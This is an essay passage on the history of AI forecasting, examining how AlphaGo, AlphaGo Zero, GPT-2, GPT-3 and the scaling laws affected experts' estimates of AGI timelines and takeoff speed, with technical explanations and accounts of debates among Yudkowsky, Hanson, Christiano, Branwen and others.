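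Reactions to the Atari system help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who had found AlexNet too narrow should have been more impressed when deep learning mastered several games, while someone who expected a different route should have discounted both results. Yudkowsky's remark therefore suggests that he found AlexNet too narrow, unless AlphaGo had by then changed his mind about neural networks altogether. Muehlhauser's post better supports the second explanation, but he also had a simpler reason to leave AlexNet out. He was looking for trends that had held for decades and for a measure on which a certain score would reliably mean that AGI was near, and ImageNet offered neither in 2013.

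FLI's letter was probably worded mildly because a broad group had to accept it, which meant avoiding contested claims about timelines and methods. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) put the number of early signatories at over 70, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and researchers from Google and Microsoft. Two of AlexNet's three creators, Hinton and Sutskever, signed the letter, as did Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading neural network researchers. These four are unlikely to have thought neural networks irrelevant to advanced AI, so the mild wording probably doesn't reflect that view. Open Philanthropy didn't need such broad agreement when it published its own list of recent AI progress in 2016. The letter is good evidence of what a broad group would endorse in public, but little evidence of how far any one signatory had revised a timeline.

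## AlphaGo, 2016 and 2017

Existential-risk researchers wrote little about AlexNet when it won, but Yudkowsky responded to AlphaGo on the day DeepMind announced it had beaten a professional Go player, 27 January 2016. He wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that AGI might be near. Whether he was right depends on how AlphaGo worked and how much better it was than people should have expected.

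### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end, but no computer can do this for Go or chess. Chess programs get around this by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a hand-written formula, which might start by counting the pieces.

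*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives two reasons why Go is harder than chess: it has more possible games, and its positions are harder to evaluate. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 35^80, or 10^123, possible games. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. Go positions are hard to evaluate because all the stones are alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it and sometimes on stones far across the board. Nobody had found a formula for evaluating Go positions that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess.

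For about a decade before AlphaGo, most Go programs judged positions with Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, they played the game to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counted how often each side won. This brought the best programs to the level of strong amateurs, but not professionals.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network to guide it. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability of being the one to play, and a value network estimates who will win from that position.

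DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an internet Go server. Silver and colleagues report that, on positions it had not seen, the network picked the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. Its accuracy was 55.7% when it received only the board and the recent moves, without the additional features the team had programmed.

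A network that imitates people learns which moves people tend to play, which are not always the moves that win. DeepMind therefore trained a copy of the network further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy then played millions of games against itself, and DeepMind used positions from these games to train the value network to predict the winner.

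During a match, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position thousands of times, each time following one line of play. At every position along the way, it chooses the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

score = average result of the move so far + (policy network's probability for the move) / (1 + number of earlier tries)

Suppose the policy network gives move A a 40% probability and move B 30%. AlphaGo has tried A nine times with an average result of 0.50, and B twice with an average of 0.45. A scores 0.50 + 0.40/10 = 0.54 and B scores 0.45 + 0.30/3 = 0.55, so AlphaGo tries B next. If that try yields 0.30, B's average falls to 0.40 and its score to 0.475, and AlphaGo returns to A. AlphaGo therefore mostly searches promising moves but keeps checking the alternatives.

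When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of it with the result of one quick game played from there to the end. It adds this average to the record of every move on the search path. When its thinking time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which simulated thousands of games before each move.

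### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, three months before the announcement, and won all five formal games. Brundage pointed out that Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Fan was a second-dan professional, well below the top rank of ninth dan, and sceptics noted that hundreds of players ranked above him worldwide. AlphaGo also won 99.8% of its games against other programs.

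In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a ninth-dan professional, four games to one, losing only the fourth. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the program was probably far stronger than Lee and that its moves only looked like mistakes because people could not follow them. In the fourth game, AlphaGo played some strange moves that really were mistakes, and lost. Yudkowsky added a note admitting that the loss partly invalidated his argument, and called the program probably "superhuman with bugs".

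### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. According to DeepMind (2017), it started with only the rules and completely random play. Unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, it did not use hand-programmed features or quick games played out to the end, and a single network replaced the separate policy and value networks.

AlphaGo Zero's training relied on the fact that a network plays better with search than without it. The system played against itself using search, and after each game DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

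After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A version trained for longer won 89 of 100 games against the program that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May. In the commentary published with the paper, the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that programs based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", as quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

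Although AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, it needed about five million games to reach a superhuman level, according to the summary published with Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. A person playing ten games a day would take almost 1,400 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero could do it because a computer can simulate Go exactly and work out who has won each game. Few problems outside games can be simulated and scored this way.

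In March 2016, Brundage wrote that it was too soon to say whether AlphaGo could learn from self-play alone, and that if it ever did, people should raise their estimates of how general and scalable modern AI methods were. Nineteen months later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone.

### Yudkowsky's argument of January 2016

In his post of 27 January, Yudkowsky warned that people outside the field are too easily alarmed. But he wrote that AlphaGo was a sign of a short timeline, unlike Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or robotic cars. It alarmed him because it suggested to him that "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that existing algorithms had begun to touch on its foundations. He didn't claim that deep learning itself would lead to AGI.

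Yudkowsky reasoned that chess-style search copes badly with Go, while human masters learn to play largely by intuition because the brain's way of learning happens to generalise well to the game. If deep learning could do something similar, and a single network design could also learn many different Atari games, he thought researchers might be getting close to algorithms that generalise as the brain does. He considered AlphaGo's success much more likely if AGI needed few further breakthroughs than if it needed many.

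He added that he had previously said in private conversation that a neural program far above the trend in Go would be a warning sign. If so, he had committed himself in advance, but there is no record of the conversation to check. He also named a possible next sign, a similar jump in programs' ability to write code.

One critic replied that the same reasoning would have led to a false conclusion about chess. Chess masters play with the same brains as Go masters, so when a computer beat the world chess champion, someone could have concluded that machines had reached the foundations of human thought. Yudkowsky's best defence is that he was judging AlphaGo's method rather than its victory. Deep Blue depended on chess knowledge that people had written into it, which was useless for anything else, whereas AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from examples.

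In January 2016, though, that contrast was less sharp than it sounds. AlphaGo had learned from human games and used some hand-made features, and people with a great deal of Go expertise had designed its training. AlphaGo Zero removed the human games and the features, so Yudkowsky's argument was stronger in October 2017 than when he made it. Brundage had a different objection. He thought recent AI research had found general methods for building narrow systems, not general ones. That objection still applied to both programs, because a network trained on Go could play only Go.

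Yudkowsky also wrote that AlphaGo was "a break of at least one decade faster than trend", and credited this to its creators. But Silver and colleagues had called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", which describes expectations rather than a measured trend.

### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Several people had forecast when a program would beat the best human players:

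| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 |
| Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | 2014 | About 2024, if programs kept gaining one dan a year |
| Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who led work on a near-perfect poker program | 2015 | 2020 at the latest |

Newspapers and DeepMind's staff repeated Coulom's ten-year figure, but Brundage objected that it was one opinion among several and that nobody had surveyed expert opinion properly. He pointed to Yamashita, who had simply extended the trend and missed by about a year. Yamashita was partly lucky, because progress slowed after 2011 and the same method would have given a later date in 2015. Bowling's estimate comes from a conversation that Brundage reported only after the Fan Hui match. Bostrom's forecast, which was about eight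 years too late, matters most for the history of existential-risk research because he was a leading figure in the field and published it two years before AlphaGo beat Lee.

Adjusting for hardware makes a large difference. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs). Apart from a Facebook program with 64 GPUs, Brundage found no rival that used any GPUs or more than about 36 CPUs. The smallest tested version of AlphaGo, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

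The rivals were also improving quickly with neural networks of their own. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months. DeepMind and a team in Edinburgh had independently shown that networks could predict expert moves, in papers of December 2014 and February 2015, according to a University of Alberta timeline. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of reported performance, and that it was unclear whether it was ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. Nobody ran Zen or Crazy Stone on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's, so the comparison that would have settled this doesn't exist. (Open Philanthropy also thought it debatable how surprising AlphaGo was.)

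In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano roughly calculated how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the trend in Go programs. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was some 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at that rate but took five, putting it eleven years ahead. Some of the gain came from better hardware, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top, so Christiano first reduced his estimate to between seven and nine years, then settled on about ten.

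Christiano's figures for the version that beat Fan Hui are very different. He estimated that it was four or five "stones" (a unit of about 230 points) stronger than the best program of four years earlier, and that the usual gain was one stone a year. That puts it at most a year ahead of the trend, and he attributed one of the stones to hardware. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the unit in hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph of the earlier trend predated AlphaGo. If Christiano is roughly right, Yudkowsky's figure of a decade fits AlphaGo Zero much better than the program Yudkowsky was writing about.

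AI Impacts might have produced a more careful figure. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of possible research projects, which described Go, adjusted for hardware, as a "particularly important" case to check. But Go is not among the 21 completed case studies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020. The investigation does cover chess, in which the best programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

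### The forecasts for the Lee Sedol match

In 2021 Yudkowsky also recalled that superforecasters, people with exceptional records on forecasting sites, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had not disagreed. Another participant in the discussion looked up the forecasts. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, AlphaGo's chance of winning was 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, a similar site. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks.

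Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters specifically, while both sites' figures included everyone. He may have remembered some individual forecasts correctly, but more than 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo more than a 20% chance. Most people expected AlphaGo to win, so its victory alone gave anyone little reason to revise a timeline in March.

These forecasters already knew about Fan Hui, so their forecasts don't show that AlphaGo was unsurprising. An older Metaculus question, on whether a program would beat a top human player during 2016, is a better guide to the surprise in January. Its median was around 30% before the announcement and 90% afterwards, which means the odds rose about twentyfold, from 0.43 to 9. This measure is still imperfect, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened, and because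 someone could have given 30% for 2016 while being almost certain of a win by 2018.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

### The exchange with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky made that admission in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, through better algorithms and eventually through an AI that improved itself. Hanson expected many firms to trade specialised components, with none far ahead of the others. He also put great weight on accumulated knowledge. In a post quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson described an AI researcher's lesson that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learned slowly mainly because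 they knew so little.

During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate because a single company with one big insight had overtaken everyone else in Go without buying components from the firms that already sold Go programs. Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software* that firms often make sudden gains on a single product, such as a Go program. He argued that an AGI able to do nearly all the work in an economy would be more like a nation, where thousands of separate improvements add up and growth is steadier. He asked for a dataset of software projects in which AI programs stood out as both unusually general and unusually prone to large jumps.

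In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) turned to Hanson's point about knowledge. He wrote that DeepMind had discarded the understanding of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger program. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being unbeatable by them, without any AI improving itself. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go's closed rules made self-play possible. But he thought progress in Go should not have happened this way if AI progress really depended on expert knowledge and a market in components.

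Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as another, and said he had never claimed that there were no more to find. He thought that most problems still require complicated combinations of tools, and that the best evidence about AGI would be how complicated very capable, broad systems turn out to be. He considered one capable system that relied mainly on one simple tool to be little evidence either way.

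Several readers thought Hanson dismissed the result too completely. One pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a more complicated program and played better, rather than just adding to the existing set of tools. That counts against the idea that AIs learn slowly because they know little, at least where a computer can generate unlimited practice, but it does little to weaken Hanson's argument about a whole economy. Seriously weakening that argument would require simple methods to keep displacing specialised ones in less artificial tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

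### Timelines, takeoff and breakthroughs

People arguing over AlphaGo conflated three claims: that AGI needs fewer breakthroughs than people had thought, that it will arrive sooner, and that AI will go quickly from modest to overwhelming ability once AGI is close (a "fast takeoff"). Yudkowsky's January post was mainly about the first two claims, and his dispute with Hanson was mainly about the third.

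The claim about breakthroughs depends on how general AlphaGo's methods were. Its lead over other Go programs is weak evidence of generality, since a large team could have built a very strong program out of tricks that worked only for Go. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence because it worked with so little knowledge of the game.

AGI could arrive sooner if it needed fewer breakthroughs, but more computing power could also shorten the timeline. Brundage noted that more hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. This gave anyone who expected companies to keep buying much bigger computers a reason to expect AGI sooner. Hanson was not persuaded by this argument either. He thought progress averaged over all tasks had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

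How suddenly performance rose matters for takeoff, and the answer depends on where one starts counting. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than thirty years to go from a human beginner's level to surpassing the best players around 2017. Yudkowsky, considering only the top of the human range, joked that programs had been level with the best players for "a week in late January". Lee's win in March shows that he was exaggerating, but programs did pass the best players quickly.

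He also argued, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over earlier AI. If a small final improvement could do that, a nearly complete AGI might give little warning. Christiano, by contrast, thought Go programs could improve so much at once because almost nobody had invested in them before, and that a technology worth billions would attract enough effort to make its progress smoother. The steadier record in chess, which had attracted more effort for longer, fits his explanation.

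Someone could accept Yudkowsky's view of takeoff without expecting AGI soon. If progress depends on rare insights, the next one might be decades away and still have sudden effects. Christiano's view is also compatible with a short timeline, since heavy investment can make progress both steady and fast. Yudkowsky's posts record his own reasoning, and MIRI explained its plans separately in a 2017 strategy post.

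## GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws, 2019 to 2020

Brundage had argued that researchers had found general methods only for building narrow systems. This objection became harder to maintain in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models were trained only to predict the next word, but they could attempt translation, factual questions and many other tasks.

### Why predicting words produces other abilities

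A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The "loss" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten, the loss is about 2.3, the same as for guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers call that number of equally likely tokens, ten in this case, the perplexity.

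Many kinds of knowledge help a model lower its loss. Continuing "The French word for cheese is" takes a little French, and continuing "412 plus 95 is" takes addition. In *The scaling hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) describes roughly what a model learns as training lowers its loss, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

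After that, each gain is smaller and harder to get. If a model chose between "he" and "she" at random in a story about a woman called Janelle, any reader would notice the mistakes, but they would add less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss. Branwen estimates human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and thinks good models fall short of people mostly on text whose next word depends on facts or reasoning, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt.

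Branwen admits that this argument alone never convinced him. It suggests that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to be very capable, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one. Only experiments could show whether training would need more text than exists or a network far too large to afford, or whether the network would use up its capacity on superficial patterns.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

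OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model until November because it was worried about misuse. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to each new task by "fine-tuning" it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-2 could attempt tasks without this step. For example, it could translate a little French, although OpenAI had tried to filter out all text that wasn't in English and only 10 megabytes of French remained.

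*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 28 May 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus books and Wikipedia |
| Perplexity on Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of English text (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
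| Score on CoQA, questions in a conversation about a passage (out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 |
| Correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions | 4% | 14.6% |

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, gives the size of GPT-2's training set. The test scores come from Brown and colleagues. None of these scores involved fine-tuning. GPT-3 was also given no worked examples, but OpenAI gave GPT-2 some example questions and answers for Natural Questions.

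GPT-3 did better still when its input included examples. For instance, a user could type ten English words with their French translations, then an eleventh English word, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern. Brown and colleagues called this "few-shot learning". The examples don't change the model's weights, so it retains nothing from them when it starts on a new text. On the TriviaQA quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than those of systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for the quiz.

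Averaged over 42 benchmarks, larger models also gained more accuracy from examples than smaller ones did. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, says GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to pick up tasks from few or no examples.

GPT-3 may not have learned anything from the examples. They might only have indicated which task from its training data the user wanted, and Brown and colleagues say they don't know how often this happened. Their best evidence of real learning comes from artificial puzzles that were unlikely to appear on the web. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. But no model of any size could reverse the letters of a word, even with a hundred examples.

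GPT-3 had other clear weaknesses. It did no better than chance, at 49%, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and its longer passages repeated or contradicted themselves. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8, slightly above an older fine-tuned model's 69.0 but far below the best fine-tuned system's 89.0.

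Some of the test material was also in the training data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove it, but a bug left part of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and suspect parts of each benchmark and found little difference in most cases.

### The scaling law

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would work better. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

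loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

This is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.79, a reduction of about a fifth. The table starts from a hypothetical loss of 3.0.

| Compute | Fraction of loss remaining | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 3.00 | 20 |
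| 10× | 0.89 | 2.67 | 14 |
| 100× | 0.79 | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 2.12 | 8 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. But the loss can never reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so even a modest reduction can remove a large share of the avoidable loss. If the lowest possible loss were 1.5, for example, a fall from 3.0 to 2.38 would remove about 40% of the avoidable loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the lowest possible loss may be the more meaningful measure, though they didn't know what that lowest value was.

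The law holds only if the developer has enough data and chooses a sensible model size for the budget. Other design choices mattered surprisingly little. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, keeping the number of weights fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent. This may be the paper's most important result for estimating how many breakthroughs AGI needs, since it suggests that developers could keep improving models steadily without new design ideas.

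Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a growing budget. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and training it on about twice as much data. This looks odd at first, because the loss falls slightly faster when the data grows than when the model does. But, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a developer pays in compute for both:

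compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. This took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, floating-point operations, hundreds of thousands of times as many as AlexNet used eight years earlier. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to correct the earlier advice on dividing a compute budget. They showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, which means GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it learned from.

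The law summarises experiments, and nobody had derived it from a theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local fits that can differ from one setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their law. They calculated that it had to fail eventually, because it would predict a lower loss than the amount of data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer doing 10^15 operations a second). GPT-3 took about 3,600, so OpenAI was testing the law fairly close to where it might have failed.

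### What the law predicted about GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size, and the loss stayed close to the scaling law's predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

Nobody had a similar curve for what the models would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Arithmetic is the clearest example. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of anything harder. GPT-3, the largest, got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. It had memorised few, if any, of the answers, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17.

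The gap in model sizes and the scoring method make the jump less mysterious. Each of the smaller models was at most two or three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 was thirteen times the size of the next one down, so a model in between might have had an in-between score. The tests also counted only completely correct answers. If the answer to a three-digit addition is treated as three independent digits, accuracy per digit rose from at most 46% to 93%, which is a big improvement but not the sudden appearance of a new ability. Scores on most other tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Still, nobody could have predicted from the loss curve in January 2020 that the next model would be able to add three-digit numbers, and Branwen knew of nobody who had made a numerical forecast of when such abilities would appear.

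How far GPT-3 should have changed a forecast depends on what the forecaster already believed. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives 20% to the view that AGI needs few further breakthroughs. If she ignored the scaling paper, she might think GPT-3's loss had a 90% chance of staying on the predicted curve if few breakthroughs are needed and a 60% chance if many are. Seeing it stay on the curve would raise her credence in the "few" view to 27%. If she had accepted the scaling paper in January, she might have put those chances at 95% and 90%, and her credence would reach only 21%, because she would already have made most of the revision that the curve justified.

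GPT-3's new abilities could still have surprised a researcher who fully trusted the loss curve. She might have learned a lot from seeing that an ordinary-looking drop in loss was enough for three-digit addition, but only if she had thought the "many" view made this unlikely. Hardly anyone had written down what that view ruled out, so it was easy to decide afterwards that GPT-3 had refuted it, or that it had always allowed for GPT-3.

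Branwen tried to connect loss to ability by asking what the next drop in loss might bring. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would cut it by roughly another 30%. The first two figures appear to be in different units, because he calculated GPT-2's loss with base-2 logarithms, while the formula he used for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by only a quarter. The mistake made his case look weaker than it was, because if a 25% cut separates GPT-2 from GPT-3, another 30% cut might matter at least as much.

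### Who revised, and after which result

Most of the people who said GPT-2 had impressed them said so later, so it is hard to tell how much they revised their forecasts at the time. Branwen recalled that it "had surprised everyone". The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, one of GPT-3's best-known critics, thought GPT-2 was the real advance because it was the first to show what a much larger network of this kind could do. Neither said it had changed when they expected AGI.

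The scaling paper reached a smaller audience, but some of its early readers were forecasters. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra for discussions and comments on drafts, so both knew about the results at least four months before GPT-3. Cotra would soon publish a long forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy. The acknowledgement doesn't show how much either of them revised their views. OpenAI's researchers had seen the evidence first and were confident enough to spend millions of dollars on a model far larger than any they had tested. Several of them, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later left to found Anthropic.

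Branwen had read the scaling papers too, but didn't fully believe them. Other companies had trained models of up to 17 billion weights, and their results made him think the scaling curve was starting to flatten. He expected models much larger than 100 billion weights to be hard to justify. GPT-3 persuaded him to take seriously the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple networks become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. When he became interested in AI in 2004, he had thought this was close to numerology. In 2020 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right", but he also said the hypothesis had grown more plausible every year since 2010, so GPT-3 was the last of several revisions to his view. He gave no median date before or after GPT-3.

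His essay carries the same date as the GPT-3 paper, but he kept adding to it. One passage refers to late October 2020, so the essay can't show what he thought on the first day. He noticed that the paper itself attracted little attention. Interest grew in July, when OpenAI let some outsiders use the model and they posted its output.

By 28 July, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, had drawn a more urgent conclusion. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, he defined an overhang as a period when people could build transformative AI but haven't realised it, until someone tries and the system turns out to be much more capable than anyone expected. He thought companies could already build something far more powerful than GPT-3, and he expected GPT-3 to prompt projects a hundred times larger at firms such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

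Branwen agreed that companies could afford this, and estimated that much larger models would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. But he doubted that Google or DeepMind would try, because he thought their leaders didn't believe in scaling. Branwen's view proved closer to the truth over the following months. Nine months after Jones's post, no company had announced a training run with anything like a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and Jones had come to think the post rather shrill. Jones had been wrong about how quickly companies would react, but he may still have been right about what they could build.

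Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published one of the few revised AGI forecasts from 2020 that gave numbers for both the old and new estimates. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work.

| Probability of AGI | Date given in 2015 | Date given in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

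Irpan moved his 10% date for AGI ten years earlier and his median date five years earlier, but kept his 90% date at 2070. The wait until his median date fell from 35 years to 25, and half of that drop came from the five years that had passed between the forecasts. His earlier forecast also predates AlphaGo and GPT-2, so the change can't all be attributed to GPT-3.

The collective forecasts from 2020 are harder to use. In August, the forum LessWrong ran a thread in which readers posted probability distributions for when AGI would arrive. The thread is a good record of what they believed three months after GPT-3, but it doesn't show how much their views had changed. Metaculus opened a question about the date of "weakly general" AI in January 2020, too late to capture any reaction to GPT-2. Its median could also shift because new people joined, even if nobody changed their mind.

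### What the sceptics claimed

Shortly before GPT-3 came out, a group of language researchers noted that doubling the size of the best model had recently added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They concluded that making hardware and datasets many times larger "is not the path forward". GPT-3 soon disproved the claim that scaling had stopped helping on this test, raising the best score from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt and to 86% with them.

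Size was only part of the reason, though. Brown and colleagues also improved the test by giving the model examples which showed that the answer should be exactly one word. With those examples, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights beat the previous best model, which had 17 billion, so the sceptics had underestimated what people could get out of small models as well as larger ones.

Nostalgebraist titled his response to GPT-3 "a disappointing paper". He argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that its benchmark results were unimpressive for its size. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, remembers this view as the consensus, but he disagreed with it and may exaggerate how widely it was shared.

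The first claim was right about the design, and Brown and colleagues said much the same. That might disappoint a researcher looking for new methods, but a forecaster who wanted to know whether developers needed new methods would learn more from a larger version of an existing design than from a new one. The second claim was fair for SuperGLUE and several other tests, on which fine-tuned models did much better than GPT-3, but less fair for TriviaQA and LAMBADA. Branwen thought the usual benchmarks also missed what was most impressive about GPT-3, such as its humour and its ability to write in many styles.

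In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist expected people to make wonderful things with larger models, but didn't think the models would be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He thought they would remain weaker at abstract reasoning than at other tasks, and that their improvement at it would matter little.

Later results counted against the prediction about reasoning. In 2022, researchers found that models did much better at mathematical and commonsense problems if the examples in the prompt included intermediate steps. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes how the instruction "Let's think step by step" could help even when the prompt contained no examples. Some of the weakness that critics saw in GPT-3 therefore came from how people had been prompting it. Nostalgebraist did allow that language models might one day become parts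 of an AGI.

Brown and colleagues themselves expected that training ever larger models only to predict text would eventually reach a limit, and they suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and training on human judgements. Someone could therefore consider GPT-3 a major step and still doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI.

In December 2022, more than two years after GPT-3's release, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that OpenAI's new chatbot, ChatGPT, had led him to think GPT-3 was stronger than he had believed. Barnett, a sceptic of short timelines, had tried GPT-3, but he wasn't good at writing prompts and often got incoherent replies. He attributed the change in his view of GPT-3 mainly to his earlier ignorance, since he didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities.

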